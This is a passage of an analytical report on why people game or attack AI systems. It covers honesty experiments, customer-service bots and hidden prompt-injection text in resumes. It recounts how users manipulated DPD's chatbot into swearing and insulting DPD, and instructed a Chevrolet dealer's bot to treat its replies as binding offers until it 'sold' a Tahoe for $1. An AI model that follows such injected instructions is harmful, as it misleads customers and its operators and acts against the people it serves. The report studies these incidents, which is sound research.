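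How people see a machine's role may matter as well. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* reports a field study and four experiments in which people behaved less ethically towards AI cast as a servant than towards AI cast as a partner. It attributes this to moral disengagement, which means finding reasons why one's usual standards don't apply. Espartel and colleagues found no sign that moral disengagement explained their results, but they compared AI with people, not one kind of AI with another. The two explanations could both be right if people make excuses for mistreating a servant but don't need any to cheat a machine that they think can't judge them.

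### Do humanlike machines help?

Kim and colleagues found that people behaved more ethically towards machines with humanlike features. The marketing site Science Says, summarising what appear to be the same four experiments, reports that people were 18.5% less likely to act unethically with chatbots that had features such as a human name. But in Zurich, people lied almost as much to a recorded human voice as to a form.

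One possible reason is that people who heard the recordings knew no person was listening, so the voice gave them no audience to impress. A name and a personality might instead make people imagine that a chatbot has feelings and feel guilty about lying to it. Robots that seem aware of the situation may discourage cheating in another way. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites research in which people cheated less near a robot or an on-screen character that signalled such awareness than when they were alone, even when it could not intervene.

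The conflict could also come from the methods. People in Zurich actually lied for money, whereas much of the research on customers asks people what they would do in an imagined situation, and it is easy to imagine being nice to a friendly chatbot. Also, only 69 people called the automated system, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the voice.

### Machines that can catch a liar

Lying in the coin experiments carried no risk, but people who try to fool a fraud filter or a workplace monitor can get caught. Protte and Mir Djawadi added this risk in an experiment with 170 students in Paderborn, Germany. Each student privately drew a card with a number from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported, unless a check exposed a lie. Nearly all the cards were 2s, which the students didn't know, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

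Higher reports were more likely to lead to a check, and bigger lies were more likely to lead to a penalty. A winner who had drawn a 2 and reported a 6 had a 60% chance of a check and, if checked, a two-thirds chance of a penalty that cut the prize to €15. The overall chance of the penalty was 40%, so the lie was worth 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60 on average, compared with €30 for telling the truth.

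Some students knew these rules, while others knew only that a person or an algorithm would decide whether to check them and whether to reduce the prize.

| Who checked, and what students knew | Lied at all | Reported a 6 falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 47.9% | 12.5% |
| Algorithm, known rules | 48.8% | 9.7% |
| Person, hidden rules | 39.5% | 20.9% |
| Algorithm, hidden rules | 57.9% | 47.4% |

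When students knew the rules, they treated the algorithm and the person alike. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that knowing the odds made the decision a calculation, so feelings about who was checking mattered less. A person still looked at the winner's card when the algorithm was in charge, which may have made the two conditions more similar.

When the rules were hidden, students who lied to the algorithm told bigger lies than those who lied to the person (an average of 3.7 above the true number, compared with 3.1). This comparison involves only 39 liars and is barely significant (p = 0.044), and the share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the four groups. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that people tell bigger lies to machines, but little evidence that they lie to machines more often when they can get caught.

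Risk alone doesn't easily explain the bigger lies, because nearly all of the students considered people more error-prone than machines, which should have made lying to the person more tempting. The students may have resented the secrecy. According to Tyler's theory, people object to treatment like hidden rules, and lies were also bigger when a person applied such rules. But secrecy could also lead to bigger lies without resentment, since students who don't know the odds can't tell how much a smaller lie would reduce the risk, and may as well tell the biggest one.

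### When an attack seems worth it

All of these motives fit into one simple rule. A person subverts a system when

gain − expected penalty − guilt or shame + satisfaction from hitting back > 0.

The gain is what the person gets from cheating, minus the time and trouble it takes. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by how much the person would lose if caught. One can value guilt and satisfaction in pounds by asking how much the person would pay to avoid the guilt or enjoy the satisfaction.

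Suppose that a customer is tempted to tell a shop that a £20 parcel never arrived. There is a 10% chance that the shop will find out and close the customer's account, which is worth £80 to them, so the expected penalty is £8. Lying to the shop's employee would cost them £15 in guilt, and they have no grievance. All of these figures are invented, and they add up to −£3, so the customer stays honest. A change in any one of the terms can tip the decision:

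| Situation | Gain | Expected penalty | Guilt or shame | Satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £20 | £8 | £15 | £0 | −£3 |
| The parcel is worth more | £30 | £8 | £15 | £0 | +£7 |
| The chance of getting caught falls to 2.5% | £20 | £2 | £15 | £0 | +£3 |
| A bot replaces the employee | £20 | £8 | £10 | £0 | +£2 |
| The customer is angry with the shop | £20 | £8 | £15 | £5 | +£2 |

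The shop receives the same false claim in each of the last four cases, so it can't tell why the customer lied unless the circumstances change.

An act that earns the customer nothing would be stronger evidence of resentment, but it should also be rarer. If feeding the bot nonsense to spite the shop carried the same penalty and guilt as lying to it, the customer would need more than £18 of satisfaction to do it, whereas £5 was enough to make them tell a profitable lie. Resentment may therefore show up mostly as extra gaming, where it is hardest to distinguish from greed, and only occasionally as sabotage.

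The terms are not fully independent, either. Tyler's account would suggest that a customer who thinks the shop had no right to impose the bot may feel less guilty about lying to it, without taking pleasure in revenge. Satisfaction can also come from amusement instead of anger, as it may have for the customer who ordered 18,000 cups of water.

### What each explanation predicts

Gain, low guilt and grievance can all affect how much people subvert a system at once. Considering what would happen if only one of them did helps show how they differ.

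| Change | If only gain matters | If only low guilt towards machines matters | If only grievance matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards rise or checks weaken | More subversion | Little change | Little change |
| A person replaces the machine, with the same chance of detection | No change | Less subversion | No change if people still have no choice |
| People get a choice or a hearing | No change | No change | Less subversion |
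| Subversion no longer earns anything | It stops | It stops | It continues if it hurts the operator |

The explanation in the "low guilt" column works only if people still want the money, because a lack of guilt is not itself a reason to cheat. If it is right, people should cheat a company's most popular bot as much as an unpopular one when the stakes are the same.

Grievance should also affect whom people target, since someone who resents one organisation's deployment should have little interest in harming an unrelated company's bot. Research on blame supports this distinction, because people seem to hold less against a machine than a person. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) found that customers resisted unfavourable treatment less when it came from an AI. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* describes five studies from 2026 in which people judged AI more favourably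 than humans for upholding existing moral rules, because they suspected it less of ulterior motives.

These findings count against a simple version of the resentment argument, since replacing a harsh official with an algorithm might make people less angry. They weaken the argument less if people blame whoever installed the algorithm. A customer may believe that the chatbot has no ulterior motive but that the bank installed it to save money.

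### An experiment that could separate them

To separate all three explanations, researchers would need to keep the stakes the same and vary both whether the system is imposed or chosen and whether people report to a machine or a person. If people simply chose for themselves, cheats would tend to choose the machine, as they did in Zurich. Researchers could avoid this with an approach suggested by the experiments in which students voted on fines. They could ask everyone for their preference and then let a random draw decide whether it counts.

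One participant could act as a manager, giving the others someone to blame. The manager would decide whether the others report to a person or a machine, and would keep any money this saves. The draw would determine whether the manager's decision or the individual's preference applied. Those who wanted a person and got the machine would have the most reason for resentment, so the researchers should also give some of them the machine for an innocent reason, such as a staff shortage.

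Everyone would then report coin tosses for money, and afterwards could give up some of their pay to spoil the manager's records. If low guilt is the main cause, people should lie more to the machine than to a person, whether or not they chose it, and hardly anyone should spoil the records. If grievance matters, lying and spoiling should both increase when the manager overrules people's choice, even by making them report to a person they didn't want.

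An experiment testing whether people cheat a machine more when it is imposed on them would have to be large. In the Zurich study, people reported about eight percentage points more successes to the form than to the person on the phone. If individual reports varied as much as they did there, detecting an effect of imposition half that size would take roughly 330 people per group.

The nearest existing test is of people who cheat with a machine's help. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When a machine reported for them and they set its dial anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% asked for full accuracy. The figures were almost the same whether people assigned a machine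 had to use it (a study of 597 people) or could report the rolls themselves instead (a study of 801).

Forcing people to use the machine made no visible difference to how much they cheated. However, about half of the people with a choice declined to use it, and those who accepted may already have been less honest. If so, the group that had to use the machine should have cheated less than the volunteers, so compulsion could have increased cheating even though the figures were similar. The machine also acted on the participants' behalf, so they had little reason to resent it.

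The second Zurich experiment allows a rougher comparison, because 88 of the people who chose how to report went on to do so. By the same formula as before, people who chose the form lied about roughly 32% of their failures, compared with 23% among people assigned to it. Those who chose to call lied about roughly 19%, compared with 8% among people assigned to call. If grievance increased cheating, people who got their choice should have cheated less, but they cheated more. However, they were doing the task for a second time, and Cohn and colleagues warn that practice might have increased cheating, or that honest people, who expected to earn less, might have been more likely to drop out.

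## Tricking and abusing customer-service bots

Unlike the people who reported coin tosses in Zurich, customers who contact a help desk usually start with a complaint, such as a missing parcel or a bank fee they don't recognise. Many now have to get past a bot before they can talk to a person. If resentment makes people attack AI systems, it should show up in customer service, but it is hard to isolate because a customer may be angry about the parcel, the bot, or the company's decision to put the bot in the way.

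### The bot as gatekeeper

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, describe the typical service bot as a gatekeeper that handles some requests and passes the rest to a person. They surveyed 400 people, in two waves, about a recent contact with customer service. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while human agents resolved 79% to 87%.

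These figures help explain why customers may dislike a bot that saves time on average. Suppose a bank's customers wait ten minutes for a person, and the bank introduces a bot that takes two minutes and resolves 40% of requests. If everyone has to try the bot first, the average time falls to 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 minutes, but the 60% of customers who still need a person now spend 12 minutes. The bank can truthfully report a shorter average wait even though most of its customers are worse off.

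Kagan and colleagues also ran experiments in which people earned a fixed sum once a simulated request was resolved. Participants chose between queuing for a server that always succeeded and going straight to one that might fail and send them to a queue. They avoided the second option more often than they would have if they had cared only about saving time, even when nothing on the screen identified either server as a bot or a person. They disliked both the uncertainty and the transfer. In preliminary tests that changed only the labels, people showed no particular aversion to the bot, though knowing that the gatekeeper was a bot put more people off when the waits were long. So part of what looks like hostility to AI is probably hostility to gatekeepers, which unhelpful human gatekeepers might also provoke.

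Surveys suggest a stronger dislike of bots themselves. Of 503 consumers surveyed by the research firm Metrigy, 80.1% said they would prefer a human agent even if they were sure the AI would resolve their issue. But survey respondents gave up nothing by stating a preference, while participants in the experiments gave up time for theirs. Experiments that represent agents only with on-screen labels may still understate the aversion. When Kagan and colleagues had research assistants play the live agents, aversion to the bot rose slightly.

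Customers may also keep pressing after a bot turns them down. The consultancy Bain claims in *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) that a refusal "feels less legitimate" from a bot than from a person, so a customer disputing a fee will insist on a human, if only to have someone to argue with. Bain gives no data for this, and Garvey, Kim and Duhachek found that customers resisted unfavourable treatment less when it came from an AI. Asking for a person is also weak evidence that a customer finds the bot's refusal less legitimate, because a customer who thinks an employee could cancel the fee loses little by asking for one, whatever they think of the bot.

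### Finding out late that a person was available

In *Chatbots and service failure*, Huang and Dootson (2022) studied how 145 people would respond to a chatbot that failed them when a human employee was available to help. Telling people about the employee late in the conversation made them more likely to deal with their emotions than with the problem, which strengthened their intention to be aggressive.

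This was true only of people who did not feel heavily involved in producing the service. Among those who did, an early offer of a human led to more aggression, according to Dootson's university, QUT. Dootson suggests that an early offer may show these customers that the company has staff but doesn't value its customers enough to start them with a person.

Theories of resentment can explain both results, even though one is the reverse of the other, so the results don't test those theories much. A customer who learns at the end that an employee was there all along knows that the company could have acted differently, which is one of Folger and Cropanzano's conditions for blame. Tyler and Lind would expect people to mind being treated as unimportant. The researchers had not expected the reversal, and with 145 people divided by both timing and involvement, it could be a chance finding.

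The study also provides little evidence about imposition, because it varied when people learned of the way out, not whether they had one. It measured only what people intended to do.

### Angry customers and humanlike bots

Many companies give their bots a name and a face. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) investigated in *Blame the Bot* whether this helps when customers are angry. They began with 461,689 conversations between customers of a European mobile phone company and its chatbot, from September 2016 to August 2017. The bot appeared as a cartoon of a young woman and had a web page listing her likes and dislikes.

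Since every customer met the same bot, the researchers counted how often each customer used its name, as a sign of treating it like a person. They measured anger with software that counts anger-related words. Customers rated 34,639 of the conversations, giving an average of 2.16 stars out of five. Neither anger nor using the name predicted the rating on its own, but angry customers who used the name gave lower ratings (an interaction of −0.167, p = 0.05). Some of the anger arose during the conversation, so the bot's mistakes may have contributed to it.

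Open anger seems to be rare in the logs, where the software classified well under 1% of customers' words as angry. It would have missed sarcasm and politely worded anger, but these customers evidently did not spend most of their time abusing the bot. They sent fewer than four messages per conversation on average.

Crolic and colleagues then ran four experiments in which people recruited online imagined a problem with a camera order and chatted with a simulated bot. For some, the bot was called "the Automated Customer Service Center". For others, it was called "Jamie", had a face and wrote in the first person. To make people angry, the researchers added details such as time on hold and being passed from one representative to another. The table shows how the angry participants responded when the bot did not clearly solve the problem and nobody had warned them about its limits.

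| People analysed in the whole experiment | What angry participants rated | Plain bot | Humanlike bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| 365 | The company, out of 7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| 171 | Intention to buy, out of 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| 302 | The company, out of 7 | 4.63 | 3.90 |

Calm participants showed no such penalty. Sad ones, in a supplementary experiment, were actually more satisfied with Jamie (2.53 stars against 1.90).

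Crolic and colleagues think that a humanlike bot raises hopes that it then disappoints, and that angry people punish the company for the disappointment. Before the chat, people expected more from Jamie, the humanlike bot (5.50 out of 7), than from the plain bot (4.94), although they rated the two about equally afterwards. The penalty disappeared when the bot solved the problem, or when it warned people in advance that it was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. The warning's effect is the best evidence for the explanation, because high expectations did not do significantly more damage among angry people than among calm ones.

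*AI Chatbots*, a conference paper from Bond University, examines customer aggression, which is closer to an attack than low ratings or lost sales are. The paper reports that customers were more aggressive towards humanlike bots than plain ones when the bot said something inappropriate, but were aggressive towards both when the service itself failed, for example because a payment didn't go through.

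Kim and colleagues found that people behaved more ethically towards humanlike machines, so giving a bot a human name might discourage a calm customer from lying for a refund, though it might make an angry customer more hostile.

Other design choices may also affect anger. *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (Septianto, 2026) describes a study in which people with a service problem felt more relief after using a text chatbot than a voicebot, perhaps because typing gave them time to cool down. In another study, customers responded better to a robot that recognised their anger than to one that said vaguely that it understood they were feeling bad. Neither change gives customers a choice or a say, so if such changes were enough to prevent attacks, the attacks would have more to do with how the conversation went than with the company's right to impose the bot.

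### A missing parcel and a rude poem

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a pianist and conductor in London, contacted the courier firm DPD about a missing parcel. According to Barrhead News, he said that the chatbot couldn't give him a phone number or any information about the parcel, and couldn't put him through to a person. He told Sky News he got so frustrated that he "tried to find out what it actually could do". He asked for a joke, then for a poem about bad chatbot service, and then encouraged the bot to swear. It did all three, and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world.

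Beauchamp posted the conversation on X, where it had 1.1 million views two days later, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK parcel firm disables AI after poetic bot goes rogue* (2024). DPD disabled the AI part of its chat and blamed an error after a system update. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (2024) reports that the chatbot seemed to be back online by the following Monday.

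Beauchamp's grievance came before the trick. He had a real problem, had tried to solve it honestly and had found no way to get help outside the chat. Greed can't explain the trick, since it earned him nothing and his parcel was still missing.

Still, he doesn't sound like he wanted revenge. Most likely, he started out of frustration and kept going because it amused him. He wrote that he had spent an "entertaining 10 minutes" with the bot, and joked to ITV that he wouldn't blame DPD for holding his parcel hostage. He mostly complained that the bot was useless, although his post also objected that DPD had replaced its customer service chat with a robot. (DPD said it used AI alongside human staff.)

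On this reading, the design of the service mattered even if resentment was mild. He would probably never have asked the bot for a poem if it had passed him to someone who could trace the parcel. His ten minutes of effort were trivial by the standards of computer security, but they embarrassed DPD because the bot was so easy to manipulate and he had an audience.

### The one-dollar Chevrolet

A month earlier, Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at electric cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White noticed that the site's chat window was "powered by ChatGPT" and asked it to write some code to see how general it was. It did, and his screenshots spread from Mastodon to X. Other people then visited the site to see what else they could make the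 bot do.

One user, a developer named Chris Bakke, instructed a car dealer's bot to describe each of its replies as a legally binding offer. VentureBeat reports that it then agreed to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe, which normally starts at $58,195, for $1. The deal wasn't binding. Fullpath, which supplied the bot, shut it down on that dealer's site, and other dealers began to disable theirs.

Nobody in these accounts had a grievance. White was shopping and got curious, and visitors who found the chat window annoying could ignore it. Most seem to have wanted a funny screenshot, though some may have hoped for free access to ChatGPT, as The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* mentions.

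Yet this bot faced far more attacks than one disappointed customer could make, and some people kept trying for hours. *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023), by Fullpath's chief executive, reports 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things, 99% of which failed, and hundreds of attempts to hack it, all of which failed. Horwitz had an obvious interest in reporting a high failure rate, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused. Even on these figures, about 30 attempts succeeded, and one was enough to make the news.

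In the formula for total attack, publicity mainly increased the number of people who encountered the system. Horwitz insists that real shoppers don't behave like this, which seems fair because many of the attackers were not shoppers. Treating the dealer's customers better would not have kept these attackers away, but the ban on suspicious users that Fullpath introduced might do so.

The two viral videos from Taco Bell's drive-throughs also show how weakly anger and trickery are linked. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes one in which a customer became increasingly angry as the AI kept asking him to add drinks to his order. In the other, a customer with no apparent grievance seemed to crash the system by ordering 18,000 waters.

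### What customers admit to

Surveys of ordinary customers find a lot of frustration and rudeness. The software company Quantum Metric found that 42% of British consumers admit to being ruder to AI chatbots than to human staff, according to TechRadar's *Rude Britannia*. TechRadar attributes this to a belief that the bots don't solve problems. But people might also be ruder to a bot because it has no feelings to hurt, just as they lie more readily to machines even when they have no grievance. Someone can also be rude to a bot while answering its questions honestly.

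Avoidance is another common response. *AI is transforming the customer experience* (2026), from the answering service AnswerConnect, reports a survey of 6,000 people in which 31% said they would hang up if they reached an AI. Customer Service Manager notes that this share had risen from 29% in October 2025, while the share frustrated with AI agents had risen from 54% to 59%. AnswerConnect sells human call-answering, so it benefits from such findings.

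Zhang, Liang and Wu (2024), in *When chatbots fail*, found that people felt anger and even betrayal when a chatbot let them down. These people coped by seeking support, actively dealing with the problem, accepting the situation or withdrawing. None of these responses is sabotage, though dealing with the problem might include tricking the bot.

The tricks most closely tied to imposition are probably the ones people use to reach a human. Giving a bot deliberate nonsense until it fails is adversarial, unlike repeatedly asking for a person, which a well-designed bot should respond to. But a customer who does this wants a human and has no reason to continue after reaching one. Gartner advises companies to give customers a visible path to a human and to avoid "containment traps", meaning bots designed to keep every request from reaching staff. Following that advice should remove the motive for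 these tricks, but it would not deter pranksters.

False refund claims are the hardest to trace to a motive. Customers have good reason not to admit making them, and the claims look the same to the company whether the customer was greedy, felt little guilt or was angry.

This evidence doesn't show what percentage of attacks on service bots come from resentment. The DPD case shows that a frustrating bot can prompt an attack, and the Chevrolet case shows that thousands of attempts can happen without any grievance. Famous incidents don't show which is more common, because people share conversations that are funny rather than typical.

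Companies could estimate from their own logs what share of attempts to trick a bot are linked to refused requests for a human, by checking whether the bot refused such a request before each attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bot has 100,000 conversations and refuses a request for a human in 5,000 of them. Customers try to trick it in 1,000 conversations, and 150 of these attempts follow a refusal. The attempt rate is then 3% after a refusal and about 0.9% otherwise. At the lower rate, the 5,000 conversations with a refusal would have included about 45 attempts, so roughly 105 of the 1,000 attempts are linked to the refusal.

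Even those 105 might not all come from resentment. Some customers would be trying to reach a person, and those who ask for one may have more money at stake. The count would also miss customers who were already angry from an earlier conversation. A company could measure the effect more accurately by offering a transfer to a randomly chosen half of its customers and counting tricks in both halves, including among customers who took the transfer. This would show how many tricks result from not offering a transfer, but not how many of those come from anger rather than from wanting to reach a person.

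## Gaming automated hiring

Job applicants have more to gain from fooling an AI system than most customers have from fooling a service bot. Getting past screening software may lead to a job, so self-interest alone could explain why applicants try to trick it. But they also have reason to resent the software, because they have no say in which software an employer uses and often nobody tells them about it. In a survey covered in Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026), 81% of American job seekers said that an employer had turned them down in the past year without a conversation.

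The trick researchers have measured best is hiding text in a resume so that software reads it but people don't. This is both gaming and a form of prompt injection, because the applicant wants the text to change how the software rates them.

### Hidden text in real resumes

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real resumes for text that applicants had hidden to influence screening. The resumes came from hireEZ, a recruitment company that collaborated on the study. One dataset covers July 2024 to November 2025 and holds 83,277 resumes from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The other covers July 2019 to December 2025 and holds 113,405 resumes from the systems in which employers store and sort applications.

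The researchers' software flagged 2,030 resumes, or about 1%. They call this a lower bound because the software may have missed some cases, though it also raised some false alarms.

From 2019 to 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of resumes in the longer-running dataset contained hidden text. The share jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the recent dataset, it fell from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. According to the study's abstract, the practice has increased over the past one to two years, but the study's figures show a peak in 2024 and a decline since. If the resumes in the longer dataset were spread roughly evenly across half-years, each half-year had some 8,700, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large rise and fall.

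The share of resumes with hidden text fell in the recent dataset, but their number still grew because total applications rose faster than the share fell. An employer that has to check every resume therefore has more resumes with hidden text to catch.

Over 90% of the cases in both datasets consisted of hidden keywords, qualifications or work experience, most often lists of skills. Only 9.5% of the cases in the recent dataset, and 4.3% in the longer one, included instructions to the AI. Such instructions, the kind of prompt injection that security researchers mostly study, appeared in roughly one in 900 recent resumes.

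Applicants of all kinds hid text in their resumes, at fairly similar rates. The table shows the share of resumes with hidden text by education level.

| Applicants | Recent dataset | Longer dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.19% | 0.91% |
| Bachelor's degree | 1.07% | 0.95% |
| Master's degree | 1.26% | 1.14% |
| PhD | 0.56% | 0.57% |

The PhD figures rest on only 12 resumes with hidden text. In both datasets, entry-level applicants and executives hid text more often than average, and managers did so least. Zhang and colleagues suggest that beginners face stiff competition and executives have a lot at stake, while people in the middle can rely on their track record. This explains the pattern by what applicants stand to gain. Resentment could explain the beginners' behavior equally well, since young entry-level workers are also unusually distrustful of hiring, but it is harder to see why executives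 would resent screening software more than managers do.

### Why surveys give much higher figures

In *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a survey of 1,200 American job seekers by the hiring software company Greenhouse, 41% admitted to using prompt injections, and 52% of the others were considering it. The 41% figure is about forty times the share of resumes in which Zhang and colleagues found hidden text. Geography doesn't explain the gap, because the rate among North American applicants in their recent dataset was 1.01%.

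The 41% figure is a share of people and the 1% figure is a share of resumes, so averaging them would make no sense. The survey counts anyone who has hidden text in a resume even once, though most of their resumes may contain none. If everyone sends the same number of applications, 41% of people could account for 1% of resumes by hiding text in about one application in 41. Some people probably tried it once and stopped, but applicants often reuse a resume, hidden text included, so occasional use is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

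A better explanation may be that some respondents misunderstood the question. Greenhouse describes prompt injections as "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters", but its release doesn't give the question's wording. Someone who has never heard the term might think it means prompting a chatbot to work a job ad's keywords into their resume. That would be an easy mistake, since 74% of the job seekers used AI.

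The differences between professions support this suspicion. *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the practice was most common in IT (65%), followed by banking or finance (54%). In the resume study, however, technology applicants hid text at close to the average rate (1.26% in the recent dataset). If the survey and the study had measured the same behaviour, technology workers should have stood out in both. They may have stood out in the survey because they use AI more for everything.

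In a later Greenhouse survey, 62% of American respondents in 2026 had tried at least one tactic to get past screening software, and a third of those had inserted hidden text, according to Human Resources Director. That is about 21% of all respondents, half the figure from a year earlier. Some of the drop may be real, since the resume study also found a decline. But if the newer survey asked about hidden text in plain words, it may also have excluded people who misunderstood the earlier question.

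Sampling could also matter. Greenhouse doesn't explain in its release how it found its respondents. If it used a paid panel, some people may have clicked through without reading, which inflates the figures for rare behaviour. hireEZ's resumes come from one platform, and some belong to employee referrals, who have less need to fool a filter.

Missed cases can't account for much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 resumes that their software had passed and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, up to 3% of passed resumes could still contain it. Even then, the total would be about 4%, a tenth of what the survey suggests.

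Employers' reports also fit the low figure better. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 22% of American hiring managers had caught applicants hiding prompts in resumes. In Britain and Ireland, 25% of employers had seen hidden text aimed at AI, according to Kitson's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (2026). Recruiters handle roughly 291 applications per hire, according to data in Axios (2026). At a rate of 1%, about three of those applications would contain hidden text, which an employer could easily overlook. At 41%, about 120 would, and it would be surprising if three-quarters of employers had never noticed one.

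Claims about growth call for the same caution. The description of a Chain of Thought podcast episode with Greenhouse's chief executive gives a 500% rise in resume hacks, but no start date or counting method. In the resumes themselves, the share containing hacks roughly doubled at most before falling again.

The 1% is the better estimate of how many resumes contain hidden text, while the 41% mostly reflects how many applicants are willing to say they tried to game the software. Neither figure exactly measures the attempt rate, because that would require following individual applicants across all their applications.

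### Gain and grievance

Most of the evidence from the resumes fits self-interest. The hidden text was almost all flattering, and none of the kinds Zhang and colleagues describe would harm an employer without helping the applicant. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that text promoting an applicant can raise their rank with some screening models, mostly when applicants are similarly qualified and few others use it.

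Many applicants also lie in ways that have little to do with AI. Of the American job seekers who told Greenhouse in 2026 that they had tried to get past screening software, 40% had claimed skills they don't have and a third had hidden text. Claiming false skills can deceive human recruiters as well as software, so resentment of the software doesn't easily explain it.

The practice also predates current AI screening. Some of the resumes from 2019 already contained hidden keywords, and Fortune (2024) described the trick as having "been around for years" when it resurfaced, so language models can't have provoked it originally. Resentment could still have been a motive, because employers also imposed the older keyword filters on applicants, who may have resented them too.

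Hidden text then became rarer while distrust was high. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 46% of American job seekers said their trust in hiring had fallen over the past year, and 42% of those blamed AI directly. If distrust were the main reason for hiding text, the share of resumes containing it should have risen that year. Zhang and colleagues suspect the share fell because employers had become more aware of the trick and applicants feared getting caught. This would fit the idea that applicants weigh the gain against the penalty, but Zhang and colleagues have no direct evidence for their explanation.

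Gain doesn't easily explain the trend either. Recruiters handled about 100 applications per hire in early 2021, according to the Axios data, so applicants in 2025 had nearly three times as many rivals and more reason to look for an advantage. Yet they hid text about as often as before. Publicity may have mattered more than either motive, since Zhang and colleagues attribute the jump in 2024 to growing public awareness of prompt injection.

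The falling share of resumes with hidden text may not mean that fewer people were hiding text. AI tools let applicants send far more applications. If honest applicants increased their output more than the others, the share would fall even if everyone who hid text kept doing so. The trend is therefore only moderate evidence against distrust as the main cause.

Most of the evidence for grievance comes from what people say. Fortune described the revival of hidden keywords as applicants' "effort to fight back" against AI screening. Paoli quotes Paddy Lambros, chief executive of an AI career agent company, as saying that applicants adopted AI tools so quickly because they had "felt short-changed" by recruitment for years. But Lambros was speaking on applicants' behalf, and about AI tools in general, most of which people can use honestly.

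Greenhouse's *Make hiring work for everyone* states that 47% of candidates believe they need AI to level the playing field. This figure covers every use of AI, and by "level the playing field" candidates might mean getting even with employers who use AI on them or just keeping up with other applicants who use it. Only the first motive involves a grievance against the employer.

The 2025 survey's questions on video interviews come closest to covering motives for deception. Of the American job seekers, 36% said they had used AI to change their appearance, voice or background. Of those, 59% wanted to look more professional and 37% wanted to hide their physical appearance or identity traits. People in the second group may have expected discrimination, which is a kind of grievance, but they were protecting themselves rather than retaliating. They may have feared prejudice from human interviewers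 as much as from AI.

Only 8% of job seekers in the same survey said that AI makes hiring fairer. Some of the other 92% presumably see no difference, so the figure doesn't show how many think AI makes hiring less fair. Fairness is also only part of perceived legitimacy, since an applicant could think that a filter treats everyone equally and still object that nobody consulted them about using it.

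More importantly, the release doesn't show whether the people who distrusted AI were the ones who tried to trick it. Greenhouse could check this by comparing the rate of attempts among those who had lost trust with the rate among those who hadn't. A difference would still be hard to interpret, because someone with 200 rejections has more reason to resent the software and also needs a job more badly.

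An employer could run a better test by telling a random half of its applicants that, if the software rejects them, they can see the reasons and correct any mistakes. The software would score both halves the same way, so hidden text would help applicants equally in each. Some applicants might cheat less merely because an appeal makes rejection less final, but if the promise made no difference, it would be good evidence against grievance as a motive. If about 1% of applicants hide text, the employer would need roughly 4,700 people in each half to detect a fall to 0.5%, and about 35,000 to detect a fall to 0.8%. A large recruitment platform could run a test of either size.

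### Walking out of AI interviews

Applicants who object to AI can also leave. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), a survey of another 1,200 Americans, 38% said they had dropped out of a hiring process over an AI interview, and another 12% said they would.

Applicants who leave a hiring process over AI give up a chance of a job, so their withdrawal is some of the best evidence that applicants care about how employers use AI. It counts as refusal rather than adversarial use. The most common trigger was a recorded video interview that AI scored with no human present (33%), followed by employers not disclosing how they would use AI (27%) and AI monitoring during the process (26%). Tyler's theory of procedural justice would predict the first two, since they concern the absence of a person or of notice. In the same survey, 70% said that nobody had clearly told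 them beforehand that AI would evaluate them.

But applicants may also leave because the interview seems a waste of time. Of those who completed an AI interview, 51% never heard back and only 28% reached the next round. An applicant with several other openings might sensibly skip an interview with those odds, without feeling wronged.

Later surveys suggest that few applicants object to AI interviews in principle. In a Greenhouse survey of job seekers in several countries, 10% said they would withdraw if no human conversation were available at first, according to Human Resources Director. Kitson reports that only 8% in Britain and Ireland would refuse an AI interview outright. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 38%, since they concern future choices and partly cover other countries. They are consistent with people leaving over particular features of an interview, such as secrecy,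 that employers could change. Job seekers said they would be more willing to take an AI interview if a human reviewed their answers (49%) or the employer explained how it would evaluate them (40%).

Applicants who object most strongly to automated hiring may drop out, just as callers who object to an automated system may switch to a human when they can. Any gaming by the applicants who remain is therefore more likely to come from ambition than from anger. Objectors are less likely to drop out at the resume stage, because applicants often don't know that software is screening them and would have to avoid many employers to escape it.

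### How people respond to unfair algorithms

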